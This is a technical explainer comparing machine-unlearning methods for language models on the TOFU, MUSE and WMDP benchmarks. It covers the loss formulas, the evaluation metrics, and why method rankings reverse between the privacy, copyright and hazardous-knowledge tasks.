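# Why unlearning methods change rank between privacy, copyright and hazardous-knowledge tasks

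## What is being compared, and what counts as a ranking reversal?

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never learned some part of its training data. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that part may be facts about a private person, the text of a novel still in copyright, or knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted data would work, but it is too expensive to do for every request. Researchers have developed many cheaper methods that adjust the finished model, and they rank these methods on public benchmarks.

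An unlearning method that ranks first at removing facts about people often falls behind other methods at removing a copyrighted book or knowledge of dangerous viruses. To tell whether such a reversal means anything, we need to know what each benchmark measures and what each method does inside the model.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a common software framework for this research, describe the usual set-up. The *forget set* holds the data whose influence should go. The *retain set* holds other data, which developers use to protect what the model should keep, or to test whether it kept it. The *original model* still has the unwanted knowledge. The *retrained model* never saw the forget set, and where one exists it serves as the standard for success. *Utility* is how well the unlearned model still does what it should. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey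 of the field, put the goal in one line: among all the output distributions $p$ that a method can reach, find the one closest to the retrained model's distribution $p^*$,

$$p_u=\arg\min_{p} D(p,\,p^*),$$

where $D$ is some measure of distance. A method can miss this goal from either side. Under-forgetting leaves traces of the old knowledge. Over-forgetting pushes the model past the retrained one, for instance into gibberish whenever a certain name comes up, where a model that had never heard the name would simply have guessed.

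### What the forgetting is for

Unlearning for privacy has a legal basis in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot answering questions about them. Unlearning should remove both the facts and any sign that the model was trained on them. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model. If an outsider can still work out that the record was in the training data, they learn that the patient probably has the disease. A test that tries to tell training data from other data is called a *membership inference* test. It penalizes over-forgetting as well as under-forgetting, because a model that assigns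 one patient's record an unusually low probability also reveals that the record was once in the training data.

Copyright raises a different worry. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and a rights holder's most obvious demand is that the model not reproduce the protected text. Lee and colleagues also link copyright to word-for-word copying, but they add a stricter demand, that the model fail questions about what the book says. A model might meet the first demand but not the second if it can't reproduce any sentence of a novel but can still answer questions about the plot because it was trained on reviews.

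Hazardous-knowledge unlearning targets a whole field of expertise, rather than a single document or one complainant's data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for this because the usual safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is weak. Attackers can get round refusals with prompts called "jailbreaks", but a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful if the model no longer has the knowledge. The method has to remove the field using limited samples, ideally without damaging the model's knowledge of related but ordinary biology or computer science. It hardly matters if an outsider can tell that the model was trained on virology papers, because this harms nobody. Over-forgetting is therefore a much smaller fault here than in the privacy case, provided the model keeps its other abilities.

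Researchers disagree about how deep the forgetting must go. Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the knowledge inside the model, from suppression, which only stops the model from revealing it. They suggest that data-protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. That suggestion is in tension with the argument from jailbreaks, because a determined attacker hopes to find knowledge that is only suppressed. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether simple classifiers could read the answers from the unlearned model's internal states. The standard benchmark scores, however, measure only what the model outputs.

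### The benchmarks

Dorna and colleagues call TOFU, MUSE and WMDP the most cited and most used benchmarks in the field. The three correspond roughly to the three aims.

**TOFU**, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, stands in for the privacy case. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, each with a birthplace, a birth year, a genre, awards and parents' occupations, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned (further trained) two language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. Since the authors do not exist, the models' knowledge of them can only have come from this fine-tuning. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions) and keep the rest. The retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned only on the authors to keep. In late 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* described TOFU as the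 de facto testbed for language models.

TOFU's original measure of forgetting takes some unpacking. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, one takes a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $A$ of five wrong answers in the same style, and computes the *truth ratio*

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

The exponents correct for the length of the answers. A model that knows the fact gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, so its ratio is low. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distributions of these ratios in the unlearned and retrained models, and its p-value is the *forget quality* score. A high value means the test detects no clear difference between the two models. A method therefore scores well by matching the retrained model, and making the model more ignorant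 than that does not raise the score.

Utility on TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, on real authors and on general facts about the world. One very low number reduces a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48.

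**MUSE** (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text, and its two corpora behave as separate tasks. In MUSE News, the forget set is 889 BBC articles published after August 2023, about 0.8 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the retain set is other BBC articles. In MUSE Books, the forget set comes from the Harry Potter novels, and the retain set is articles from a fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) puts the Books forget set at four of the seven novels, about 1.1 million tokens. Lee and colleagues chose base models that had not seen the material. For News they used Llama-2-7B, which came out before the articles, and for Books they used ICLM-7B, whose training data did not include the novels. They fine-tuned each on the forget and retain sets together to get the original model, and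 on the retain set alone to get the retrained one.

MUSE reports several kinds of forgetting separately. The *verbatim memorization* test prompts the model with the opening of a passage from the forget set and scores how closely its continuation matches the true one, using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. The *knowledge memorization* test scores answers to questions about the forget set in the same way. A membership inference score measures privacy, and answers to questions about the retain set measure utility. The target for both memorization scores should be the retrained model's score, not zero. The retrained news model still scores 33.1 out of 100 on questions about articles it was never trained on, because some answers can be guessed or share words with a wrong guess. MUSE's other two criteria are how well a method handles larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

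**WMDP**, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers the third aim. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing truly dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, so Li and colleagues collected questions on knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is close to it, or forms one component of it. The forget set is separate text, taken from biology papers in the PubMed database and from the code-hosting site GitHub. A method therefore never trains on the test questions, whereas on TOFU it trains on the same facts that are tested. The chemistry questions are mostly for measurement. Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to general ability.

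No retrained model exists for WMDP. The usual test model, Zephyr-7B, learned biology during general training, so a proper comparison would require retraining it from scratch on data with the whole field removed. The target is therefore chance accuracy, which is 25% on four-option questions. Utility is accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and utility on MMLU.

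| Benchmark | What should go | Usual original model | Retrained model? | Target for forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5; later Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | Behave like the retrained model | Retained authors, real authors, world facts |
| MUSE News | 889 BBC articles | Llama-2-7B | Yes | Behave like the retrained model | Questions on other BBC articles |
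| MUSE Books | Harry Potter novels | ICLM-7B | Yes | Behave like the retrained model | Questions on a fan encyclopedia |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | No | 25% accuracy (chance) | MMLU |

The split in the fourth column follows from how the models acquired the knowledge. On TOFU and MUSE, experimenters added it by fine-tuning, so leaving it out takes little compute. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) prefer WMDP because fine-tuning on a narrow corpus can itself weaken a model's general abilities, which muddies any later measurement of utility. But WMDP's target of 25% accuracy is cruder, since it specifies how much the model should know but not how it should otherwise behave.

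### The methods

Nearly all the methods minimize a loss (a number that training tries to lower) with two parts,

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight protection gets. In what follows $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under alteration gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same quantity in the original model, and $\mathbb E_f$ and $\mathbb E_r$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

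*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training backwards. Its loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb E_f\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

falls as the forget-set text becomes less probable. The logarithm has no floor, so the loss can go on falling forever, and training can go on wrecking the model long after the text has gone. *GradDiff* (gradient difference) keeps this term and adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

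$$\mathcal L_{\text{GradDiff}}=\mathbb E_f\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_r\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

*NPO*, negative preference optimization, is a repair of gradient ascent. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) borrows from preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse answer side by side, and keeps only the worse one, which is the forget-set text. The loss is

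$$\mathcal L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_f\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_f\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. This quantity cannot fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits NPO's greater stability to that lower bound. Differentiating shows how the brake works. Each text gets the gradient ascent push multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the text loses probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues use, a text that has become a thousand times less likely still gets two thirds of the original push. Once its probability has dropped by a factor of $10^{30}$, which takes little in a long passage, the push is down to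 0.2%. As $\beta$ approaches zero the brake disappears and NPO turns back into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

*SimNPO* drops the comparison with the original model and corrects for length:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_f\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\delta\right)\right],$$

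where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ an adjustable margin. The effect is to concentrate the push on text that the model still predicts well. NPO begins by pushing every text equally, however well or badly the model had learned it. Under SimNPO with $\delta=0$ and $\beta=4.5$, one of the values Dorna and colleagues try, a text whose tokens get a typical probability of one half receives about a twelfth of the push, per token, that a perfectly memorized text receives.

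*RMU*, representation misdirection for unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on the model's internal representations, the long vectors of numbers into which each layer turns the text it has read. If $h_\theta(x)$ is that vector at some middle layer and $h_0(x)$ the original model's version of it, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb E_f\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_r\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_0(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

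where $u$ is a random vector fixed at the outset and $c$ a scale. Forget-set text ends up at one meaningless point, so that the later layers have nothing to work with, while retained text stays where it was. RMU arrived together with WMDP, and its standard recipe there alters only parts of layers 5 to 7.

*UNDIAL* teaches the model from an edited copy of its own predictions. Before a language model outputs probabilities it gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. UNDIAL takes the original model's logits $z_0$, subtracts $\beta$ from the score of the token $y_f$ that actually comes next in the forget set, and trains the model to match the result:

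$$\mathcal L_{\text{UNDIAL}}=\mathbb E_f\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_0-\beta\,\mathbf 1_{y_f})\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_\theta)\big)\Big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_r\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. With $\beta=10$, the odds of the forgotten token fall by a factor of about 22,000, while the relative probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. This gives training a definite endpoint, which gradient ascent lacks.

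*"I don't know" training* swaps each answer in the forget set for a refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$, which Maini and colleagues draw from 100 wordings, and trains on that as if it were correct:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{IDK}}=-\mathbb E_f\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_r\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Dorna and colleagues label this version IdkNLL. Their IdkDPO uses the full preference-training scheme, with the refusal as the better answer and the original text as the worse one. Both methods train the model to refuse, whereas a model retrained without data about the author would usually make up an answer.

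The newest method in this group is *PINT*, short for Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token, which Shkabrii and colleagues published in November 2026. To continue a memorized passage, a model needs an internal representation of the words so far that carries information about the word to come. PINT attacks that link. It collects the representations $Z$ at $m$ positions in the forget set together with the tokens $X$ that follow them, and lowers their statistical dependence, as measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion:

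$$\mathcal L_{\text{PINT}}=\lambda\,\frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)+\mathcal L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of representations, $L$ indicates whether the two positions have the same next token, and $H$ subtracts averages. The first term is large when positions that lead to the same token have similar representations, and the underlying measure is zero exactly when representation and next token are independent. The retain term keeps final-layer representations of retained text close to their original values, much as RMU does at its middle layer. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove that the share of forget-set tokens the model predicts correctly, beyond what guessing would give, is at most a model-dependent factor times the square root of the dependence.

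The paper's comparison of PINT with RMU helps show why the two might rank differently. Suppose a model has to forget that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If RMU moves the representations for both parents to the same random point, the later layers cannot distinguish the parents and must give the same answer for both. PINT requires only that the representations contain no information about the true answers, so the model can still make up a different occupation for each parent. The paper also proves that a small RMU loss implies a small PINT loss, but the reverse need not hold. PINT can therefore be satisfied with less damage to the representations, though whether this improves its rank depends on what the benchmark measures.

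Lee and colleagues test two further methods, which both begin by making matters worse. They train the original model on the forget set until it overfits, which gives a "reinforced" model that knows the material even better. The *task vector* method then subtracts the change in the weights,

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_0-(\theta_{\text{reinforced}}-\theta_0),$$

on the theory that a step in the opposite direction undoes the learning. *Who's Harry Potter* makes a similar subtraction each time the model picks a next token, on the probabilities instead of the weights:

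$$p_{\text{unlearned}}=p_0-\alpha\,(p_{\text{reinforced}}-p_0).$$

Tokens that the reinforced model favours more than the original did lose probability. Neither method has a retain term.

The same method name can refer to different training recipes, so a change of rank between two published tables may reflect a difference in recipe. MUSE includes three versions each of gradient ascent and NPO: alone, with ordinary training on the retain set (GDR), or with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones (KLR). Gradient ascent with GDR is also called GradDiff. These six versions, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter are the eight methods MUSE compares. Dorna and colleagues point out that NPO took a different form on TOFU than on MUSE, and that researchers had for some time run RMU only on WMDP.

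### When one method beats another

Whether one unlearning method ranks above another depends on the rule used to compare them, such as less verbatim copying or higher utility among methods that forget enough. A *ranking reversal* occurs when method A beats method B on one task but loses to it on another under the same stated rule. Because the benchmarks use different scales, the rule must use a measure that is comparable across tasks, such as distance from each task's own target.

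An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Three methods each get a forgetting score and a utility score on each of two tasks, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Author profiles: forgetting | Author profiles: utility | Hazardous knowledge: forgetting | Hazardous knowledge: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

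On author profiles, A forgets more than B and keeps more utility, so A *Pareto-dominates* B, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. On hazardous knowledge, B dominates A. Their order therefore reverses under any sensible weighting of forgetting against utility. B and C are a weaker case because their order reverses when they are ranked by utility but not when they are ranked by forgetting. C keeps more utility on author profiles and B keeps more on hazardous knowledge, but B forgets more on both tasks.

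*Kendall's tau* turns the agreement between two rankings into one number. Take every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both tasks put its members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs among $n$ methods,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, ranking the methods by forgetting gives A, B, C on author profiles and B, A, C on hazardous knowledge. Two pairs agree and one does not, so $\tau=(2-1)/3\approx 0.33$, which is mild agreement. Ranking the same results by utility gives C, A, B on author profiles and B, C, A on hazardous knowledge. Only one pair agrees, so $\tau\approx-0.33$, which is mild disagreement.

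Tau is also coarse when few methods are compared. With three methods, it can take only four values, and two random rankings would agree completely one time in six. With eight methods there are 28 pairs, and swapping two adjacent methods changes tau by 0.07.

So far each method has had one result per task, but every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $c$ above, and each combination gives a different balance of forgetting and utility. The *forgetting-utility frontier* records the best of them. If $S$ is the set of settings tried, and setting $s$ yields forgetting $f(s)$ and utility $u(s)$, then the frontier at level $t$ is

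$$U(t)=\max\{\,u(s): s\in S,\ f(s)\ge t\,\}.$$

Shkabrii and colleagues summarize a frontier by the area under it. They rescale forgetting so that the original model scores 0 and the target (the retrained model, or chance on WMDP) scores 1. They express utility as a fraction of the original model's, and cap both measures at 1. A method that reaches the target without losing utility has an area of 1, and a method that forgets nothing has an area of 0.

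The area is convenient for comparing tasks with different scales, but it hides the shape of the curve. For example, a method might have two useful settings, one that gets halfway to the forgetting target with 90% of utility intact and one that gets all the way with 60%. Its area is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6=0.75$. A second method, whose only setting reaches the full target with 75% of utility intact, has the same area. The second method is better for someone who must erase a field of weapons knowledge completely, while the first is better if halfway is enough. When two frontiers cross like this, the methods' order depends on how much forgetting the task requires.

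Dominance extends to several tasks if we treat every score on every task as a separate criterion. No method in the invented table then dominates another, because A has the best forgetting on author profiles, C has the best utility there, and B has the best of both on hazardous knowledge. Being *undominated* is a modest distinction, since a method only has to beat each rival on at least one score, and this gets easier as criteria are added. It is much harder to be best on every task, and a single dominance reversal, like the one between A and B, rules that out for both methods.

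## Does the order change between news articles and books?

The order does change between MUSE's news and book corpora, and the benchmark's own 2024 comparison is the first clear case. Lee and colleagues ran the same eight methods on both corpora with 7-billion-parameter models. Instead of tuning each method separately, they used the AdamW optimizer, a constant learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32 for all of them. The gradient ascent and NPO versions could train for up to ten epochs (passes through the forget set), but a run stopped at the first epoch in which the model's utility was below the retrained model's. For task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, the ten epochs were used to train the reinforced model instead.

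That stopping rule allows little or no loss of utility. On News, the original model's utility is 55.2 and the retrained model's is 55.0, so losing a quarter of a point ends the run. On Books, the figures are 66.9 and 74.5, so the original model is below the threshold before unlearning begins. Unless unlearning improved the model, each of the six gradient-based versions would have stopped after one epoch. The results probably show what each method does in a single pass at a fixed learning rate, which may be far from its best.

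All scores below are out of 100 except PrivLeak, whose target is zero. GDR is ordinary training on the retain set, KLR is the KL penalty, and GradDiff is gradient ascent with GDR.

| Method | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: PrivLeak | News: utility | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: PrivLeak | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 | 66.9 |
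| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −26.5 | 10.7 |
| Gradient ascent + KLR | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | −40.2 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO + GDR | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −30.8 | 22.8 |
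| NPO + KLR | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | −43.5 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | −57.5 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 56.5 | 63.6 |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint of a paper that Lee and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in April 2025. The preprint mislabels Who's Harry Potter on News as under-forgetting, although by its own definition a score of +109.6 means over-forgetting. The text gives the smallest loss of utility as 24.2%, but the table includes several smaller losses and a slight gain for task vectors. The percentage changes printed beside the scores match them to within rounding.

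### Reading the privacy score

PrivLeak is built on a membership inference test called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the tokens in a passage that the model found least likely. Lee and colleagues measure how well this test separates passages in the forget set from held-out passages that neither model saw in training. Their measure is the AUC, the area under the test's ROC curve. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, while 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation, in opposite directions. The score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

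$$\text{PrivLeak}=100\times\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

On News, the retrained model's AUC is 0.47 and the original model's is close to 0, which gives the original a score of −99.8. A negative score means the forget set still looks like familiar training text, and a positive score means it looks abnormally unfamiliar. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, the highest possible score on News is about +113. Six of the eight methods score near one end of this range or the other, so an attacker could identify the forget set almost perfectly with any of them. Ranking these six by differences of a few points would make little sense.

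GradDiff goes from +108.1 on News to −26.5 on Books, and NPO + GDR from +105.8 to −30.8. The score's reference point also shifts between the two corpora, so these changes don't by themselves show that both methods over-forget news and under-forget books. Plain gradient ascent ruins the model on both corpora, which should leave an attacker guessing at close to chance. Its News score of 5.2 fits this, since it corresponds to an AUC of 0.49. On Books it scores −25.0, probably because the retrained model's own AUC there is well above 0.5, somewhere around 0.65. Lee and colleagues warn that forget-set and held-out texts can differ in ways unrelated to training. A mildly negative score on Books is therefore weak evidence that the model still remembers the forget set.

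### Two corpora, two winners

A rights holder might reasonably ask that the unlearned model copy no more of the protected text than the retrained model does, and answer questions about it no better. Among the methods that meet both demands, the one with the highest utility ranks first.

On News, a method qualifies if it scores no higher than 20.8 on verbatim memorization and 33.1 on knowledge memorization. Plain gradient ascent, plain NPO, GradDiff and Who's Harry Potter all qualify. The two plain methods leave the model useless, and Who's Harry Potter ranks first with a utility of 28.3. On Books, the limits are 14.3 and 28.9. Who's Harry Potter exceeds both, with scores of 18.0 and 55.7, and NPO + GDR ranks first with a utility of 22.8. NPO + GDR does not qualify on News because it still scores 54.6 on knowledge memorization, although it removes nearly all copying.

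Small differences in score decide the winner on both corpora. On News, Who's Harry Potter beats GradDiff by one point. On Books, NPO + KLR misses the verbatim threshold by 2.7 points. If it had met the threshold, it would have won with a utility of 44.6, almost twice the actual winner's. Each winner's disqualification on the other corpus is more secure, because each exceeds the knowledge threshold there by more than 20 points.

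The rule lets a method pass by over-forgetting. NPO + GDR wins on Books this way, scoring zero on both memorization measures where the retrained model scores 14.3 and 28.9. A fairer version adds up how far each method's two scores are from the retrained model's, whether above or below. The order still flips between News and Books, although NPO + KLR replaces NPO + GDR as the winner on Books. Who's Harry Potter still comes first on News, 13.0 points from the retrained model, against 22.0 for NPO + KLR. On Books, NPO + KLR is 6.6 points away and Who's Harry Potter is 30.5 away.

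Who's Harry Potter and NPO + GDR also swap places when ranked by utility alone, but in the opposite direction. NPO + GDR keeps more utility on News (40.5 against 28.3) and far less on Books (22.8 against 63.6). So on each corpus, the method that meets the forgetting demand loses more utility. A fixed recipe could produce this pattern by pushing each method to a different point on its own trade-off between forgetting and utility, without either method being better suited to news or to novels. Consistent with this, no pair among the eight methods shows a dominance reversal on verbatim memorization, knowledge memorization and utility.

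### How far the two orders agree

Kendall's tau can measure agreement across the whole ranking rather than only among the winners. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO are best left out because they score zero on memorization and utility everywhere, so including them would only add uninformative agreement. That leaves six methods, which form 15 pairs.

By utility, from best to worst, the orders are:

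- News: task vectors, NPO + KLR, gradient ascent + KLR, NPO + GDR, Who's Harry Potter, GradDiff.
- Books: task vectors, Who's Harry Potter, NPO + KLR, gradient ascent + KLR, NPO + GDR, GradDiff.

Twelve of the 15 pairs of methods have the same order on news articles and books, and three are reversed, so Kendall's $\tau=(12-3)/15=0.6$. All three reversed pairs include Who's Harry Potter, and without it the two orders are identical.

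By knowledge memorization, where lower is better, they are:

- News: Who's Harry Potter, GradDiff, NPO + KLR, gradient ascent + KLR, NPO + GDR, task vectors.
- Books: GradDiff and NPO + GDR (tied), gradient ascent + KLR, NPO + KLR, task vectors, Who's Harry Potter.

Six pairs of methods are in the same order on both corpora, eight are reversed and one is tied on Books, so $\tau=(6-8)/15\approx-0.13$, about what two unrelated rankings would give. Five of the eight discordant pairs involve Who's Harry Potter, which goes from first place to last. Two more involve NPO + GDR, which drops from 54.6 on News to zero on Books. The last is between the two KLR methods, which are only 1.2 points apart on News and 3.1 on Books. Four of the six concordant pairs are weak evidence that the rankings agree, since they involve task vectors, which come near the bottom on both corpora because they barely changed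 the model. Without Who's Harry Potter, $\tau$ rises to 0.3.

Who's Harry Potter therefore causes much of the disagreement between the two rankings. On Books, it removes most word-for-word copying (from 99.8 to 18.0) but keeps 94% of the original model's score on questions about the novels and 95% of its utility. On News, it keeps only 33% of the question-answering score and 51% of the utility. The difference may come from testing a single setting, which damaged question answering in general on News but hardly affected it on Books. With several settings, the method might have performed similarly on both.

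### What else differs besides the genre

Even a clean reversal between News and Books could not be attributed to genre, because Lee and colleagues also changed other things. News uses Llama-2-7B and Books uses ICLM-7B. Before unlearning, the Books model continues passages from the novels almost perfectly, scoring 99.8, while the News model scores 58.4. Their knowledge scores are much closer, at 59.4 for Books and 63.9 for News, so Books has far more memorized text to remove but no more factual knowledge.

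The News retain set is a random split of the same pool of articles as the forget set, while the Books retain set consists of encyclopedia pages that share the novels' subject but not their style. News also has more text to retain than to forget (1.6 million tokens against 0.8 million), whereas Books has less (0.5 million against 1.1 million). GradDiff and NPO + GDR rely directly on the retain set, and both keep much less utility on Books. This may be because the Books retain set is small, or because it does not resemble the text being forgotten. The 2024 results are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

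### What later reruns found

Researchers have since run newer methods on both corpora, and they find reversals too, though seldom the same ones.

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their method, ASU, with GradDiff, gradient ascent + KLR, NPO and SimNPO, using the same two base models as the 2024 study. ASU makes a copy of the model whose attention is spread more evenly over the preceding words, which impairs its recall of facts more than its grammar. It then trains the original model to imitate that copy on the forget set.

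| Method | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: utility | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 | 14.4 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| GradDiff | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + GDR | 33.7 | 54.3 | 50.5 | 53.2 | 36.6 | 61.4 |
| NPO + KLR | 33.0 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 54.4 | 36.7 | 61.4 |
| SimNPO + GDR | 41.7 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 25.8 | 36.7 | 51.6 |
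| SimNPO + KLR | 43.8 | 60.7 | 52.0 | 13.1 | 46.9 | 68.1 |
| ASU + GDR | 8.3 | 48.0 | 46.2 | 4.9 | 19.0 | 58.9 |
| ASU + KLR | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 5.3 | 28.6 | 62.5 |

Under the rights holder's rule, ASU + KLR wins on Books with a utility of 62.5, about nine tenths of the original model's. It fails on News because it still scores 46.8 on questions about the articles. Only GradDiff and gradient ascent + KLR pass on News, and both leave the model with a utility below 1. The winner again differs between News and Books, but this comparison confirms neither 2024 winner. It did not include Who's Harry Potter, and NPO + GDR, which scored zero on both Books memorization measures in 2024, now misses both thresholds there.

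That second failure shows how much the same method's scores can vary between studies. On Books, NPO + GDR went from zero verbatim memorization and 22.8 utility in 2024 to 53.2 and 61.4 in the rerun. The original model's scores changed less. Its News scores agree to within half a point, though its knowledge score on Books fell from 59.4 to 47.1. Most of the change in NPO + GDR must therefore come from how aggressively the model was trained to forget.

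In another new reversal, NPO copies less than SimNPO on News but much more on Books. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same flip using extraction strength, a measure of how easily the model can reconstruct the forgotten text. NPO scores 0.10 and SimNPO 0.18 on News, while on Books NPO scores 0.39 and SimNPO 0.14 (lower is better). This confirmation is less independent than it seems, because the two papers' utility and PrivLeak figures for NPO agree to within about a point on both corpora, which suggests that they used nearly the same settings. The match also casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' statement that they used Llama-2-7B for both corpora, since their Books figures look like those of ICLM-7B. If the statement were correct, it would rule out the base model as a cause of the reversal.

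Zhou and colleagues tested seven existing methods as baselines for their own add-on, and the sharpest reversal involves UNDIAL. On Books it keeps the most utility of the seven, 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.69 for the original model. On News it keeps 0.19, the second worst. WGA, a reweighted form of gradient ascent, keeps 0.47 on Books and 0.46 on News. Both methods cut extraction strength to 0.023 or less on both corpora, from 0.92 on Books and 0.29 on News. The order of the two methods therefore reverses by a wide margin at nearly equal forgetting, so different stopping points on the trade-off between forgetting and utility explain it much less well than they explained the 2024 results.

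The add-on removes the part of each forgetting update that would change the model's performance on the retain set. With it, UNDIAL's utility on News nearly doubles, to 0.36, while on Books it stays at about 0.63. This hints at the cause, since UNDIAL's updates on News apparently interfered with what the model needed for the other BBC articles, but there was little such interference on Books.

The same tau calculation works for both reruns, again leaving out methods whose utility collapses on both corpora. Six methods remain in each.

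| Experiment | Agreement on copying | Agreement on knowledge | Agreement on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0.53 | −0.13 | 0.60 |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
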